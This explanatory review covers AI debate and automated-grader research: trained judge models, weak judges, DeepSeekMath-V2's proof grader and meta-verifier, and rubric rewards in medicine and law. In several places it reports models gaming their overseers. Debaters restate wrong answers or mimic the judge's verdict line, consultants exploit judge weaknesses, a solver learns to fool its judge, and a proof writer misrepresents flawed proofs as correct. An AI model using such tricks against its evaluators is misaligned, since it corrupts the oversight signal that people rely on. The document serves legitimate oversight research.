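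Training also stopped two tricks from working on the judge. A dishonest debater could restate the question together with the wrong answer, or end a speech with an imitation of the judge's own verdict line. Either trick could raise the untrained judge's error rate by ten percentage points.

The team also tried labelling the transcripts with correct answers instead of human verdicts. The human verdicts produced a better-calibrated judge, probably because they included the judges' confidence levels. This is encouraging for fields where correct answers aren't available.

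### Training the debaters on the judge's confidence

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, in a version that can read a whole story at once. Their training had two stages. First, the model learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates by people and by GPT-4. Then it debated against itself, and the judge model supplied the rewards:

1. One of the two debaters is the target. Whenever its turn comes, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate splits into two versions. After two turns there are four complete debates.
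2. The judge model reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
3. A second speech receives the judge's confidence at the end of its own debate. A first speech receives the average over the two debates that follow from it.
4. Each round yields three pairs of alternative speeches. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that works on such pairs, makes the better speech more likely while keeping the model close to its starting version.

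The standard method records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the gap. If the judge's confidence is c₁ after one speech and c₂ after the other, training aims for a preference for the first speech of

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂)))

If the confidences are 80% and 60%, the target is a preference of about 80%, whereas the standard target would be 100%. In a trial, models trained with two similar graded schemes won 71% and 67% of debates against a model trained in the standard way, and a model trained with the scheme above narrowly beat both.

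The team ran this procedure twice. Each run covered 1,252 questions with two rounds per question, which produced 7,512 pairs and required 10,016 verdicts. Training the debaters took about 20,000 verdicts from the judge model, about twelve for each of the 1,611 human verdicts it had learned from. At $25 per verdict, experts would have charged $500,000 for the judge model's verdicts and $40,000 for the human ones. The true ratio of model verdicts to human verdicts is higher, because the same judge model was also used to train the consultants and decide the test debates.

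The debaters got better at winning. The model's win rate against the average of its training versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the final version won 82.5% of debates against the version that had only imitated speeches. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the final debaters than with the initial ones. This gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Another researcher's earlier attempt to train debaters produced no significant gain. Nobody told the debaters which answers were correct, so the improvement came entirely from the rewards they received from a model of human judgement.

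### Why training consultants did not help

Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way. The consultants also became more persuasive, and the judge accepted their answer in 50% of cases (the paper also gives 52%), up from 36%. But the judge was no more accurate with the final consultants than with the first.

To find out why, the team added two intermediate conditions. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads one consultant for each answer separately, and the team averages the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants side by side, but neither sees the other's speeches. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over the stages of training. The last two columns split the questions by whether the initial debater model answered correctly on its own, which it did 66% of the time.

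| Condition | All questions | Debater model picks the right answer | Debater model picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Arnesen and colleagues give three reasons for consultancy's weakness. One is that a judge who hears only one side doesn't know how strong the case for the other answer is. Hearing both sides, even separately, adds four points. Another is that the judge can't compare the arguments directly. Putting them side by side adds another three points.

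The remaining reason is that, without an opponent, a consultant can gain more in training from exploiting the judge's weaknesses than from presenting good evidence. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial model, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant. In the final consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first speech.

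The debaters' training carried over to a second judge, so they had not simply learned the quirks of the first. Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models, and the debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. But both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses, and the team did not test the trained debaters with human judges.

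The judge model was just as accurate when each debater gave one speech as when they gave two, so it apparently gained nothing from the debaters' replies to each other, which should be part of what makes debate work. Shorter debates would make human labels cheaper, but people may depend on replies in a way that this judge model did not learn. In the human debates of 2023, stopping too early contributed to a third of the judges' errors.

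### Judges weaker than the debaters

The New York run doesn't show that a judge can be weaker than the debaters, because its judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable than its 8-billion-parameter Llama debaters. The team would have preferred a weak judge, but couldn't find one that worked. samarnesen notes that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 70B judged no better than chance and GPT-3.5 only slightly better. The New York team's informal tests of smaller models gave similar results. samarnesen suspects that these models are bad at reasoning over texts as long as a debate, regardless of how strong the debaters are. If so, judging may be too hard for models below a certain level, even if it is easier than debating.

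*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested judges with no special training more systematically. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The nine tasks had 128 questions each and included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images.

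Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all of the tasks. A harder test is whether a debate helps a judge who could simply answer the question alone. On reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, it helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037).
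- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters.

Adding six solved examples to the judge's prompt brought no significant improvement, and asking the judge to reason step by step made no difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a judge that reasons independently may disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

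They also point out that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. They suggest training models to judge debates and comparing them with human judges. Google DeepMind's team then said it was training model judges to be better proxies for human judges, mainly so that research could go faster without waiting for people. The team still expected humans to judge debates when aligning a real system, and wanted much more validation before letting models replace them.

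Google DeepMind does not appear to have published results from that work. Its next large experiment used a judge that had not been trained on human verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both a solver and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each exchange eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

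This is better evidence that a weaker judge can be enough. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the debaters started slightly below that level but soon passed it. Without any human verdicts, training with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when the answer key replaced the judge. Debate thus closed 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key.

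The experiment also gives evidence on whether a judge model stays accurate as the debaters change. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts tracking the right answers for much longer, once the researchers had limited how much the critic could write so that it couldn't win through verbosity.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the judge lost accuracy sooner. Adding a rebuttal by the solver brought the solver's final accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. In early tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal had not helped. A developer with a weak judge model could therefore use more computing time on longer debates instead of paying for more human verdicts.

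In a smaller experiment in the same study, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic's model separately as a judge and as a debater, using correct answers as the training signal. The judge learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. The debater, which had to convince Flash Lite of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. This fits the assumption that judging is easier to learn, although a judge that was noisy or hard to persuade could also explain the slow progress. The trained judge was as large as the debater, so the result doesn't support using a smaller model as the judge.

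Mathematics may also suit judge models unusually well, because a model can often check a calculation itself. It can't determine by calculation whether a treatment was appropriate or a contract fair, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be much harder to detect in such fields.

### Debates as extra input for a small model

In the New York run, the judge model's verdicts rewarded debaters. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes another use, in which a small model reads debates in order to label data for a larger one:

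1. Two copies of Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, argue over whether an answer is correct, in three turns.
2. Qwen-7B, half the size, learns to classify answers from the question, the debate and the true label. The researchers train four copies, each on different debates about the same questions.
3. The four copies label new questions, and the researchers average their predictions.
4. Qwen-14B learns from these averaged labels.

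Each task had at most 20,000 items. The small models trained on the true labels for half of them, up to 10,000, and then labelled the other half. The true labels came from existing datasets, and nobody judged the debates. If each label cost as much as a $25 expert verdict, 10,000 labels would cost $250,000.

The study measures success by how much of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on true labels the method closes:

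gap closed = (large model on generated labels − small model) / (large model on true labels − small model)

The table compares the method with plain training, in which a single small model labels the data without reading debates. The datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) and preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH).

| Dataset | Small model | Large model, plain training | Large model, with debates | Large model on true labels | Gap closed, plain | Gap closed, with debates |
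|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% | 77% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% | 69% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% | 57% |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% | 70% |

The percentages of the gap look impressive because the gaps are small. On SciQ, an improvement from 44% to 77% of the gap is 1.1 points of accuracy. On AnthropicHH, the percentages mean very little, since guessing would score 50% and the large model reached only 50.8% even with true labels.

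Most of the benefit also depended on using four small models that had read different debates. With one small model that had read debates, the large model reached 91.7% on SciQ, close to the 91.5% from plain training. With four copies that had all read the same debates, it reached 91.8%. It reached 92.6% only when the four copies had read different debates, and adding a fifth or sixth copy made little difference. A developer with a fixed set of expert labels could use this result, because all four copies learn from the same labels and each extra debate requires only computing time.

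Debate also did better than consultancy, which reached 91.5% on SciQ. But the comparison favours debate, because the debaters had three turns and the consultant had only one.

The method has a basic problem as a way to save expert labels, because the large model did best when it learned directly from true labels. A developer who has 10,000 true labels should probably train the large model on them. The experiment simulates a future in which people can label only imperfectly, with the small model standing in for the people. It is useful for that future because it shows that debates can make an imperfect labeller somewhat better.

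### The same debates before people and models

These accuracy figures don't measure how often a judge model decides as people would. Suppose a person is right about 84% of debates and a model about 77%. They agree on 93% of debates if the model is wrong wherever the person is wrong, but on only 61% if they never make a mistake on the same debate. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to show the person and the model the same debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed.

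*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) comes close to this test. The researchers measured how well pairs of human annotators agreed in their ratings of debate speeches, correcting for chance. They then replaced one annotator with a model and measured agreement again. Some models matched the human level of agreement, and Qwen-72B exceeded it. Models with more than seven billion parameters generally did better.

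However, the annotators were rating the quality of speeches, not deciding which answer was true. The stronger models also tended to give lower scores than people did. If that gap were the same for every speech, it would cancel out when a judge compares two debaters, but it would still lower the score of a single consultant.

Other researchers have tried to make models imitate particular people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the study's human participants. Carro and colleagues did something similar with beliefs about science. Their study is a rare case in which people and models judged debates from the same set. Model verdicts are cheap enough that the team analysed more than 75,000 of them, alongside 507 human decisions.

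| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to hold a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to hold a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted to hold a false belief | 16.7% | 5.6% |

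The larger models were more accurate than the lay judges because they already knew most of the answers, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well they would judge questions they can't answer alone. When Carro and colleagues prompted models to share people's mistakes, two of the three in the table moved further from the truth after a debate, while the lay judges as a group moved towards it. The third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved but was still wrong about four times out of five.

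A prompt that describes a person's beliefs therefore seems a poor substitute for that person's verdicts. The New York approach of training on real verdicts may do better, but Arnesen and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy against the correct answers, not its agreement with human judges on new debates. Measuring agreement would be affordable. If a judge model and an expert agree on 80% of debates, about 250 expert verdicts, costing $6,250, would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

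### How many human verdicts are enough

The size of the saving depends on how quickly a judge model learns from human verdicts. None of these studies measures how the model's accuracy changes with the number of verdicts, so the assumption that a modest number is enough remains untested for debate. The available results are isolated points from different models and tasks. Six examples in a prompt made no significant difference in Google DeepMind's study, and an early version of the New York training set added five percentage points. These results don't show whether 300 verdicts would have added the same five points, or whether 10,000 would have added ten.

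Researchers could answer part of this question with the New York team's data, without any new human work. They could train the same model on random samples of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 transcripts and test each version on debates about questions with known answers. If accuracy levelled off at 400 transcripts, an equivalent set of expert verdicts would cost $10,000 instead of $40,000. If it was still rising at 1,600, developers would know that more verdicts were worth buying.

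Such a curve would describe lay verdicts about short stories. A model might learn faster from expert verdicts in medicine or law, because they contain fewer mistakes, or more slowly, because it has to learn what the expert knows as well as how the expert judges. The curve would also apply only to the debaters in the sample. The New York judge had learned from arguments by people and GPT-4, and it initially accepted the Llama consultants' answers only 36% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether these consultants were less convincing or the judge was reacting to an unfamiliar style. A developer can find out which by having people judge some of the new debaters' transcripts, but would have to repeat this whenever training changed how the debaters argue.

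## Turning expert proof grades into an automatic grader: DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also needed new human labels when it trained a model to write mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on experts' grades and used it to reward the proof-writing model. They report that by the end, models supplied all the new labels for the grader. Li and colleagues cite this as large-scale training with a debate-like protocol, since one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

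Developers often train models to do mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can check. That doesn't work for proofs, because many have no final answer and faulty reasoning can still lead to the right number. Software such as Lean can verify a proof with certainty, but only after someone has rewritten it in a formal language. For proofs in ordinary prose, the usual standard is a mathematician's judgement.

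### Expert grades on a three-point scale

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from contest archives on the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and problems since 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and full of mistakes. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample from different areas of mathematics:

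- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof
- **0.5** for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap

Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs the experts graded, how long this took or what it cost. A later paper, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of the scale: it trained a similar grader on about 2,000 annotations from experts with doctoral-level training. At 15 minutes per annotation and $100 an hour, these would cost $50,000. But the experts had to analyse the whole proof, separate fatal errors from repairable ones and suggest corrections, so an hour per annotation, or $200,000, may be more realistic.

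DeepSeek's grader reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any errors, and gives a grade s′. If the expert's grade was s, the grader's reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The grader's reward is 1 for matching the expert's grade exactly, 0.5 for being one step away, and 0 for mistaking a fatally flawed proof for a perfect one. Output in the wrong format also gets a reward of 0.

### Checking the grader's objections

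This reward depends only on the grade. A grader could correctly give a flawed proof a score of 0, justify the grade with an error that doesn't exist, and still receive the full reward. That justification would mislead anyone who used it to revise the proof.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the grader's analyses too, on the same three-point scale, and trained a second model to predict these grades. They call it a meta-verifier. It checks whether each alleged error exists and whether the errors justify the grade. Its rating, R_meta, became a factor in the grader's reward:

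R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Here R_format is 1 if the output has the right form and 0 if not. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0. A grader that also gives 0 and points to the real error gets a reward of 1. If it gives 0 for an entirely invented reason, R_meta is 0 and so is the reward. It also gets 0 if it misses the error and gives the proof 1, because then R_score is 0.

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier had also supplied part of the reward, so the grader may partly have learned to produce what the meta-verifier scores highly. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier has a firmer basis because it compares each analysis with an expert's annotation of the same proof, and its ratings agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict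 raised their grader's overall score from 66.4 to 69.0, but a difference that small is inconclusive on a test of 94 proofs.

The second check therefore seems to improve the objections more than the verdicts. Models often reach the right verdict with a bad objection. Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on flawed proofs, and the average success rate fell by 12.3 points when a model also had to give a sound reason for rejecting the proof.

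Checking an objection should also take less expert time than finding one, because the expert knows where to look. Shao and colleagues say that models need fewer examples to learn to check objections than to learn grading, though they give no figures. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments with people that support the related hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than writing one.

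However, the meta-verifier can't catch missed errors, only invented ones, because it is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof obviously contains some. Only R_score penalises missed errors, and it requires a reliable grade for comparison.

### Rewarding the proof writer for admitting mistakes

The proof-writing model started as a copy of the trained grader. When the researchers asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

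R = 0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self

R_proof is the grader's grade for the proof. R_self is the accuracy of the writer's own grade multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's self-assessment. As before, a badly formatted response gets no reward.

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer identifies its fatal error and gives it 0, but nothing if the writer presents it as perfect. A proof with a minor gap earns 0.62 if the writer admits the gap and 0.50 if the writer claims the proof is perfect. The writer therefore earns the most by finding and fixing errors, and the next most by admitting those that remain.

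### How models replaced the expert labels

Training alternated between the grader and the writer. As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and the grader missed more of them, so the grader needed labels for the new proofs. At first, experts supplied these. The researchers then sped up the work by running the grader several times on each proof and giving the experts its objections to review. Finally, they automated the review:

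1. The grader analyses each new proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports a problem m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that give the lowest grade are valid, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no analysis contains a valid objection, the proof receives a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

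An expert is therefore needed only when the models raise objections to a proof but can't settle whether the objections are right. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely, so f in the cost formula fell to zero, and the researchers presumably discarded the proofs that the models couldn't settle. This saved expert labour, but the grader would probably have learned most from expert grades on those proofs.

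Repeated analysis works because a grader that misses an error once may find it on another attempt. If each attempt has an independent chance q of finding it, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 10%, this is 57% after eight attempts and 99.9% after 64. But if the grader never detects a certain kind of error, q is zero and more attempts don't help. The flawed proof then receives a 1 in step 4, and the next version of the grader trains on that label. The meta-verifier can't prevent this, since it only reviews objections.

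Shao and colleagues give little evidence that the automatic labels were good enough. They say that quality checks found the labels well aligned with expert judgements, but they don't report the rate of agreement or how many proofs they checked.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests a different automatic grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Across 14 public models, its average grades correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was 0.87. A high correlation between averages shows that a grader ranks systems much as people do, but training needs correct grades for individual proofs, and errors on those can cancel out in an average.

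### What more expert grades bought

Kong and colleagues did publish accuracy on individual proofs. The table shows how their grader's results changed as they added each part of the method. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a grader that accepts every proof or rejects every proof scores zero.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Overall score |
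|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with rewards for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained with rewards for verdicts and explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting a proof only if all eight runs accept it | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

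Buying more expert annotations lowered the overall score. The researchers had chosen proofs on which repeated runs of a grader disagreed, and most of those proofs contained errors, so the grader learned to reject proofs too often. To correct this, they had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that other strong models accepted. This raised the overall score by nearly 13 points without another round of expert grading. A developer who sends only doubtful debates to experts could create the same imbalance. Having experts write corrections may be worth the extra minutes.

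The trained grader beat GPT-5.5 by 11.5 points, which suggests that expert annotations are still valuable even when strong general models are available. The 94 test proofs were new to the grader, but it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems, which would make the test easier. The grader still rejected a fifth of the valid proofs.

### Contest results and later systems

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The first round produced 4,096 analyses per problem. At 15 minutes each, experts would need 1,024 hours to produce that many, which would cost $102,400 at $100 an hour.

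Mathematical experts then graded the best proof for each problem:

| Contest | Result | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the highest human score of 90. These grades are the best evidence that the grader stayed useful after the experts stopped labelling. If the grader had rewarded proofs that merely looked rigorous, human graders would probably have given the writer low scores. Shao and colleagues also report that every fully solved problem passed all 64 checks, and that the writer could usually identify the real flaws in its other proofs.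 They don't report how often a proof that passed all 64 checks was wrong, which a developer relying on the grader needs to know.

Contest problems are public, so a model may have seen solutions during training. Luong and colleagues report that Grok 4 (heavy) earned 76.2% on problems from the 2025 US olympiad but only 11.1% on newly written ones, a gap that such exposure might explain. Their benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, includes both kinds of problem. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a page that collects reported scores, lists DeepSeekMath-V2 at 99% on the basic problems and 61.9% on the advanced ones, with 57.7% in an attempt to reproduce the advanced result. Google's gold-medal system from July 2025 scored 89.0% on the basic problems and 65.7% on the advanced ones.

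Newer systems have overtaken both on the advanced problems. By March 2026, Wizwand listed Gemini 3 Deep Think at 76.7% and a system called Aletheia at 91.9%. But in July 2026, Kong and colleagues found that the best model they tested, GPT-5.5, scored only 64.5% on undergraduate proof problems and 48.9% on harder ones at the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

They also found that skill at writing proofs only weakly predicts skill at grading them, with a rank correlation of 0.21 on matched problems. Better writers rejected more invalid proofs, but some also rejected valid ones for trivial reasons. The assumption that judging is easier than arguing therefore fits proof grading poorly.

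### How close this comes to debate

Unlike debate, DeepSeek's training isn't zero-sum, and no model defends a rival proof. The grader is rewarded for matching a label, so it and the writer can both earn full marks if a proof is correct. The writer gains from admitting an error, whereas a debater who does so will probably lose. The writer can revise its proof in response to an objection, but it can't argue that the objection is wrong.

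The meta-verifier receives the problem, the proof and one analysis, and rates only the analysis. A counting rule then turns many such ratings into a label, so no final judge evaluates the whole exchange. Experts graded proofs and analyses in the early rounds, but in the last two rounds they saw them only for quality checks.

The method in debate theory most similar to DeepSeekMath-V2's grading is cross-examination, where the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. Both methods save effort by separating the search for an error from the check, but they give different incentives to search. Bob wins whenever he finds a real error, so he always has a reason to keep looking. DeepSeek's grader loses reward for a missed error only if the label reflects that error. In the automated rounds, the label comes from the grader's own analyses, so if they all miss an error, the grader loses no reward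 and the writer gets full marks.

An opponent rewarded for defeating the writer would have a stronger incentive to look for such errors, but also to invent objections to correct proofs, which would make the meta-verifier's job harder. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment with a critic suggests that the tradeoff can be worthwhile, since the critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of reward on the same set of proofs.

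### Fields where the expert's grade is the standard

DeepSeek's method works because the meta-verifier can expose a false objection to a proof, however fluent, by testing whether the disputed step follows. Mathematics also has an outside standard in the proof checker Lean, which *LeanPRM* (2026) uses to ground the training of a model that grades ordinary prose proofs step by step.

Even in mathematics, a grade depends partly on convention. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like notation and routine omissions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checker on 21 proofs. The checker found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs but accepted only eight of the eleven valid ones. In one case, it applied a definition literally where the human expert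 had relied on an unstated convention.

Another model can check some of a grader's objections in law and medicine. It can read the judgment to see whether a court held what a memo claims, or consult the guideline to see whether a dose is too high for a patient with kidney disease. But if the objection is that a clause is unfair or that a reply would alarm the patient, there may be nothing to consult except an expert's opinion.

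The labelling rule is harder to transfer to fields such as medicine and law than the checking is. One valid fatal objection is enough to fail a proof. But almost every treatment has a side effect, and almost every contract clause has a drawback for someone, so a thorough grader will find valid objections to good answers as well as bad ones. A rule that adopts the lowest confirmed grade would mark down both. Much of an expert's work in these fields is weighing valid objections against each other. Debate may suit these fields better, because the judge compares two answers that are both open to objection.

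The most detailed attempt in medicine is *ClinAlign*, in which 111 physicians compared pairs of answers and also revised grading criteria drafted by GPT-5.1. Three physicians all chose the same answer in 55.2% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. If their errors were independent and all pairs equally difficult, that rate would be consistent with each physician picking the better answer about 82% of the time. A single physician's verdict is therefore a much noisier target than a mathematician's finding that a step doesn't follow.

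The work was cheap, costing about $15,200 for 632.2 hours of the physicians' time at $24 an hour, or $2.16 for each of the 7,034 examples. At least two reviewers shared the average of 5.4 minutes spent on each example, so each review can have taken only about two minutes, or less if the total hours include the comparisons.

*ClinAlign* then condensed the criteria into 119 general principles, which the physicians helped to refine. One principle is that an answer to a layperson should stay on task and avoid digressions. GPT-5.1 turned the principles into criteria for 16,872 further questions without needing a physician for each one. During training, another model, Qwen3-32B, scored answers against the criteria. This is a form of distillation that stores the experts' judgement in written rules instead of a trained judge model.

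The table shows how a small model scored on HealthBench Hard, a test built on physician-written criteria, after training with different criteria.

| Training criteria | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9% |
| Criteria from the 119 principles, same questions | 24.4% |
| Criteria from the principles, with the extra questions | 27.2% |

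The physicians' revisions added only 1.7 points here, but 4.1 on the full HealthBench test. The first drafts also relied on expert labour, since GPT-5.1 already had the answer most of the physicians preferred. The larger gain came from reusing the principles on new questions. The scoring model is a weak point. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of individual criteria, but this is only indirect evidence that it agrees with physicians.

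Other projects reused the criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 of its 5,000 conversations, again using Qwen3-32B as the scorer. *MetaRubric* (2026) started from the physicians' criteria and adapted them during training. *RubricsTree* (2026) used only the part of HealthBench whose criteria physicians strongly agreed on, such as when to refer someone to emergency care. This restriction makes the reward more reliable but leaves out the contested cases, where a developer most needs an expert.

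Results in law are less encouraging. *LexReward* (2026) trained separate reward models for style, legal content and the chain of reasoning, and each improved a legal model on the dimension it scored. But *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a human-verified test that mainly covers Chinese law, found that existing specially trained reward models transferred less reliably to legal tasks than strong general models. It recommends using general models with added legal knowledge, partly because good preference data is scarce. Annotators have to know the language and the legal system, so a developer may need a new panel of experts for each country.

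*PLawBench* (2026) used expert grades to choose a judge without training one, which requires far fewer grades. Three legal experts graded the answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law, and the researchers chose the general-purpose model whose scores best matched the experts'.

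## Spot-checking verdicts: the 2026 study of code and logic debates

DeepSeek checked the quality of its automatic labels with spot-checks, which require experts to give only a small share of the verdicts. Before paying for spot-checks, a developer needs to know whether the judge model's verdicts are worth using at all. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate makes a weak judge model more accurate.

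### Five pairings of debaters and judges

In the study's version of debate, one model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. It never has to argue for an answer it didn't choose, so consultancy is a tougher baseline here than in most earlier experiments.

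The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests show whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. The researchers used the known answers only to score the verdicts and did not train any of the models.

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions:

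F1 for right solutions = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Here a is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, b the wrong ones it accepts, c the right ones it rejects and d the wrong ones it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and a perfect judge gets 1. If 74 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 74%, but its F1 scores are 0.85 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

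The table shows how the judges' scores changed from consultancy to debate, in percentage points.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1 | 95% interval | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 | +7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | +10.8 |
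| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | +0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | +1.3 |

The accuracy figures come from the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study. Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 can give a higher score to a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if the judge is guessing. According to the replies, accuracy improved in the same three pairings, although by less. Michael also doubted that a debate is adversarial when the critic is free to agree, and thought the set-up was closer to a grader with extra help.

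Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. With consultancy, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 160 wrong solutions and rejected 35 right ones for every 1,000 it saw. With debate, it accepted 87 wrong ones and rejected 34 right ones. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards flawed work, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

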